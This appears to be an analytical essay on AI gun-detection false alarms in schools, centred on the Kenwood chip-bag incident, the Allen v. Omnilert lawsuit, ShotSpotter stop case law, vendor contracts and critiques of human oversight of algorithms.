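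Kenwood may be an extreme case. The students' lawyers allege in the Lawyers' Committee's *Lawyers’ Committee Files Lawsuit on Behalf of Black Students Detained and Searched* (2026) that the alert sent to the school gave a 90 percent probability of a gun. So few of the district's alerts needed the police that anyone who took that number literally was probably far too confident.

Officers who distrust an alert won't necessarily respond more gently. Raw Story reports that, according to the complaint, officers at Kenwood disparaged the system, and one grumbled about "stupid AI cameras". They said this after finding no gun, so they may not have distrusted the system beforehand. But if they did, they still came with guns drawn, and an officer who sees even a small chance of being shot has a reason to. Better information would probably help more earlier, when a principal or dispatcher is deciding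 whether to send anyone.

### *Allen v. Omnilert*

Taki Allen and his three friends sued on November 17, 2026, in the Circuit Court for Baltimore County. The Lawyers' Committee's *Omnilert Litigation* lists the defendants as Omnilert, the county, its Board of Education, and individual school and police officials. No court has ruled on the allegations, and there seem to be no reports of a later filing.

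| Defendant | What the students allege | What complicates the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Omnilert | Its monitors missed the error and forwarded the image | District staff canceled the alert before the police response |
| School officials | They lacked adequate procedures, and the principal sent on a screenshot without checking the alert's status | The safety office followed a procedure and canceled the alert within two minutes |
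| Police | They stopped and searched the students unlawfully | The responding officers had a report of a weapon and apparently hadn't seen the cancellation |

The students base their constitutional claims on Section 1983, a federal law that lets people sue state and local officials who violate their rights, and on Maryland's Declaration of Rights, according to Bot Mutiny's *Omnilert Sued Over AI Gun Alert on Doritos Bag* (2026). They also allege negligence and gross negligence.

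Griffith (2026), in *Students sue Baltimore County schools after AI weapons detection mistook chips*, quotes the complaint's claim that school officials used the technology with "no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts." This seems overstated, since the safety office had a procedure and used it. The students have a better argument that the procedure was inadequate, because the state's inspector general found that it let canceled alerts reach the police as if they were live. They also allege that officials knew the system regularly produced false alerts. That could help them prove gross negligence, which generally requires more than ordinary carelessness.

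To hold Omnilert liable, the students have to prove a direct link between its product and what happened to them. In *A Maryland lawsuit tests whether AI gun detection companies can be held* (Eberhart, 2026), Michele Gilman, a law professor at the University of Baltimore, says that what school officials and police did afterward doesn't "necessarily erase" the company's own negligence. Courts usually ask whether the later mistake was foreseeable. It arguably was here, because Omnilert's alert went to many people and the cancellation was easy to miss on a phone. The principal's mistake is a weaker defense for Omnilert if the product's design made that mistake more likely.

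Omnilert first declined to comment on the suit, then apologized to the students. In a statement quoted in WCBM's *Students sue Baltimore Co. schools and AI company* (2026), the company said its system sends people "anything that could be a firearm" because missing a real gun is the worst possible outcome. It added that school staff canceled the alert in about two minutes and that everyone who received it was notified, which it said is "exactly why human review matters."

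The statement credits the school district's reviewers with catching the mistake but doesn't mention that the company's own monitors had let it through.

But the company may have a good answer to the claim that its monitors should have rejected the image. American courts often judge carelessness by comparing the burden of a precaution with the harm it would prevent, multiplied by the chance of that harm. By that test, which resembles the rule for doubtful images in the Oviedo case, forwarding the image to the district's staff could be reasonable. The students may therefore have a stronger argument about how the alert presented its certainty and its cancellation. They may also point to the marketing. According to Bot Mutiny, the complaint quotes Omnilert's promise of "reliable 24x7 monitoring" and its claim to tell guns from phones and hand tools.

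Omnilert also faces a suit in which a Nashville student says its technology missed a real gun. *AI Gun Detection on Trial* (Security Business, 2026) describes the case as one of the first major suits over the technology. If a vendor responds to it by forwarding more doubtful images, it risks more suits over false alarms, like the one in Maryland.

Besides damages, the Kenwood students want a court order barring the county and its schools from using Omnilert's gun detection "or comparable systems" until they have adequate procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff. Switching to ZeroEyes would presumably not get around the order. But the request, as the lawyers summarize it, doesn't include a maximum error rate. The district could satisfy it while Omnilert's monitors kept forwarding just as many false alerts, though fewer would reach the police.

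### When an alert lets police stop someone

Police can approach and talk to anyone. They need *reasonable suspicion* to detain a person briefly, meaning specific facts that suggest this particular person is involved in a crime. An arrest requires *probable cause*, a higher standard. Courts look at all the circumstances together and haven't set a percentage for either standard.

No published ruling appears to address whether a gun-camera alert can justify a stop. The closest cases involve ShotSpotter, and in the main ones the courts have upheld stops because the police had something besides the alert.

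In *United States v. Rickmon* (2020), a federal appeals court treated a ShotSpotter alert like an anonymous tip and upheld a traffic stop because 911 reports supported it. Midpage's *United States v. Terrill Rickmon* notes that the court refused to count details from 911 callers that nobody had passed on to the officer. In Wisconsin, officers found Avan Nimmer about 100 feet from the site of an alert and stopped him. The state's supreme court unanimously upheld the stop, also relying on more than the alert, according to AP's *Court backs arrest by officers responding to ShotSpotter*.

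The most recent of these rulings came from Pennsylvania's supreme court in May 2026. At about 2 a.m. one night in 2019, ShotSpotter reported five shots on a residential street in Pittsburgh. An officer arrived 10 to 15 seconds after the second alert and saw Jamar Foster leave a parked car and walk toward a house. Foster ignored orders to come back, and officers handcuffed him at gunpoint. They later charged him with drunk driving.

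In *Commonwealth of Pennsylvania v. Jamar Foster* (2026), Justice Dougherty wrote for the majority that the circumstances as a whole justified the stop. TribLive quotes him as cautioning that none of the factors alone "may be sufficient". Justice Donohue argued in dissent that the only relevant fact was that Foster was near the location of the alert soon after it went out, and that this was not enough to tie him to the shots.

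The case did not settle how accurate ShotSpotter's reviewers are. The ACLU's *Commonwealth v. Foster Amicus Brief* (2024) argued that the company's accuracy claims count missed gunshots but not alerts issued when nobody fired. But Donohue wrote that nobody had presented evidence about reliability at the original hearing, so she had to assume the shots were real. They probably were, since police said they found spent casings and a gun belonging to Foster's passenger. Still, a court can uphold a stop without evidence of how often such alerts are wrong. The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW addresses use of ShotSpotter alert in assessing reasonableness of Terry stop* (2022) advises defense lawyers not to concede the technology's accuracy.

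Prosecutors in Foster's case argued that an alert deserves more weight than an anonymous tip because the technology has "no human element" and so can't lie. But the majority opinion begins with a description of experts reviewing the sounds. Reviewers rarely have a motive to lie, but they can be mistaken. Groups supporting Foster told the court that human review doesn't remove the risk of false positives.

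Unlike a gunshot alert, a camera alert shows a particular person, which could help the police because the officer doesn't have to guess who is involved. This applies to Allen but not necessarily to his three friends, who, like Foster, were near something suspicious. The Lawyers' Committee says that police shouldn't detain students just for being near someone in an alert, and that an AI alert alone shouldn't justify a stop.

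Whether an alert justifies searching even the person in the picture depends partly on how courts see the reviewer. In *Florida v. J.L.* (2000), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that an anonymous call about a young man in a plaid shirt with a gun didn't justify searching him, even though he had one. The Court was more willing to trust informants whom police can identify and hold responsible. A ZeroEyes reviewer who calls 911 is closer to that kind of informant, so human confirmation could lead courts, as well as schools, to trust an alert more. The Court also left open whether police might need less evidence to search for weapons at a school.

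Officers can generally rely on what a dispatcher tells them. But under *United States v. Hensley* (1985), a stop is unlawful if whoever issued the report lacked reasonable suspicion, although the officers who made the stop may have a good-faith defense. At Kenwood, a police sergeant had helped cancel the alert before another officer passed the report on. A court may have to decide whether the sergeant's knowledge counts in judging whether there was reasonable suspicion.

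The officer who thanked the students for not running was right, legally as well as practically. Courts treat headlong flight from police as a reason for suspicion, so a frightened student who runs from officers responding to a false alert could give them the extra fact they need to make the stop lawful.

If courts examine reviewers' reliability, they might borrow from cases about drug-sniffing dogs. In *Florida v. Harris* (2013), the Supreme Court said that a dog's performance in controlled tests could be enough to trust its alert, unless the defendant gave reasons for doubt. It gave less weight to field records, partly because they don't show when a dog missed drugs. Testing reviewers on images with known answers would give judges similar evidence, including how often the reviewers confirm false alarms.

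### What the contracts leave open

A contract could set an error rate and say who pays when a reviewer gets it wrong. The terms that reporters and auditors have made public do little of this:

| Agreement | Promised accuracy | Who decides | Penalty for false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seminole County schools and ZeroEyes | No maximum error rate in the published clause | ZeroEyes' reviewer, at the reviewer's "sole and absolute discretion" | None in the published clause |
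| New York police and ShotSpotter | 90 percent, counting only missed shootings as errors | ShotSpotter's reviewer decides whether to send the alert | None in the formula, which rewards extra alerts |
| Baltimore County schools and Omnilert | Not reported | Omnilert's monitors, then district staff | Not reported |

The Seminole clause gives ZeroEyes control over which images become alerts, while the company says that what police do next is not its business. The district does not control which images become alerts, and it lacks the records to judge how well ZeroEyes chooses them.

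None of the reported terms cover who pays if police hurt someone because of a false alarm. Software contracts commonly limit what the customer can recover to about a year's fees. The Banner reports that Baltimore County pays $2.6 million over three years, so its limit would be roughly $870,000 under such a term. The limit wouldn't normally bind the students, who didn't sign the contract, but it could leave the district paying a larger share of any damages.

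ZeroEyes has some legal protection under the federal SAFETY Act. But the act covers claims arising from acts of terrorism, so it probably wouldn't help the company in a lawsuit over a false alarm, such as a clarinet mistaken for a gun.

### Blame and the nearest person

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when a complicated automated system fails, blame tends to fall on the nearest human operator, even one who had little control over the system. She compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, because the operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation.

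Much of the criticism over the Kenwood false alarm has fallen on the principal, although she had received no individual training and was using a phone display that could hide the cancellation. The district's main remedy was to retrain administrators. But she isn't simply a scapegoat, because she bypassed the staff she was supposed to contact, and the students are suing the vendor, the county and the school board too. Omnilert's monitor has received almost no public attention. In Oviedo, ZeroEyes defended its reviewer, and the principal there wrote a letter blaming the alert on the behavior of the boy with the clarinet.

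Ben Green, who studies government algorithms, makes a broader objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 such policies and concluded that people often can't do the oversight the policies expect. He argues that the requirement makes a flawed tool look acceptable, while the people overseeing it take the blame for its mistakes. Green proposes that before adopting a tool, an agency should have to show that the tool is suitable and that the proposed oversight works.

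His first point is weaker for gun detection than for many other uses, because people probably are better than the software at judging a flagged image. In Baltimore County, monitors removed 96 percent of what the software flagged. His point about legitimacy applies well, since few schools would buy software that produced that many false flags if nobody checked them. The legislation ZeroEyes supported in Missouri and Kansas would have required reviewers to hold certain certifications, which are evidence of training but don't measure how often a reviewer mistakes another object for a gun.

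### What a reviewer's record could show

Vendors can reply that human review makes errors easier to trace. If software sends an alert by itself, an investigator can recover the image and perhaps a score, but can't ask anyone why the image seemed convincing. If a named reviewer made a recorded decision, that person can explain what they saw. The record can also include how long they looked, whether they watched the video and whether they saw the software's score.

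Because the Baltimore County district logged its decision, the public knows which three officials rejected the Kenwood image and when. The district's timeline omits who at Omnilert passed the image on and how long that person looked at it. This may come out in the lawsuit, since the students' lawyers can demand documents and question witnesses.

The reply depends on the customer's access to the records. The Seminole County district, for instance, said it had kept just one alert. Records that stay with the vendor help the vendor find its errors, but they don't help the school or an injured student find them.

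Naming the reviewer could also make Elish's problem worse if a company blames one employee for following its instruction to send anything doubtful. The log should therefore include the instructions in force, the software's threshold and how many other images were waiting. Those details would help a court tell a careless reviewer from one who followed instructions and had four seconds to decide.
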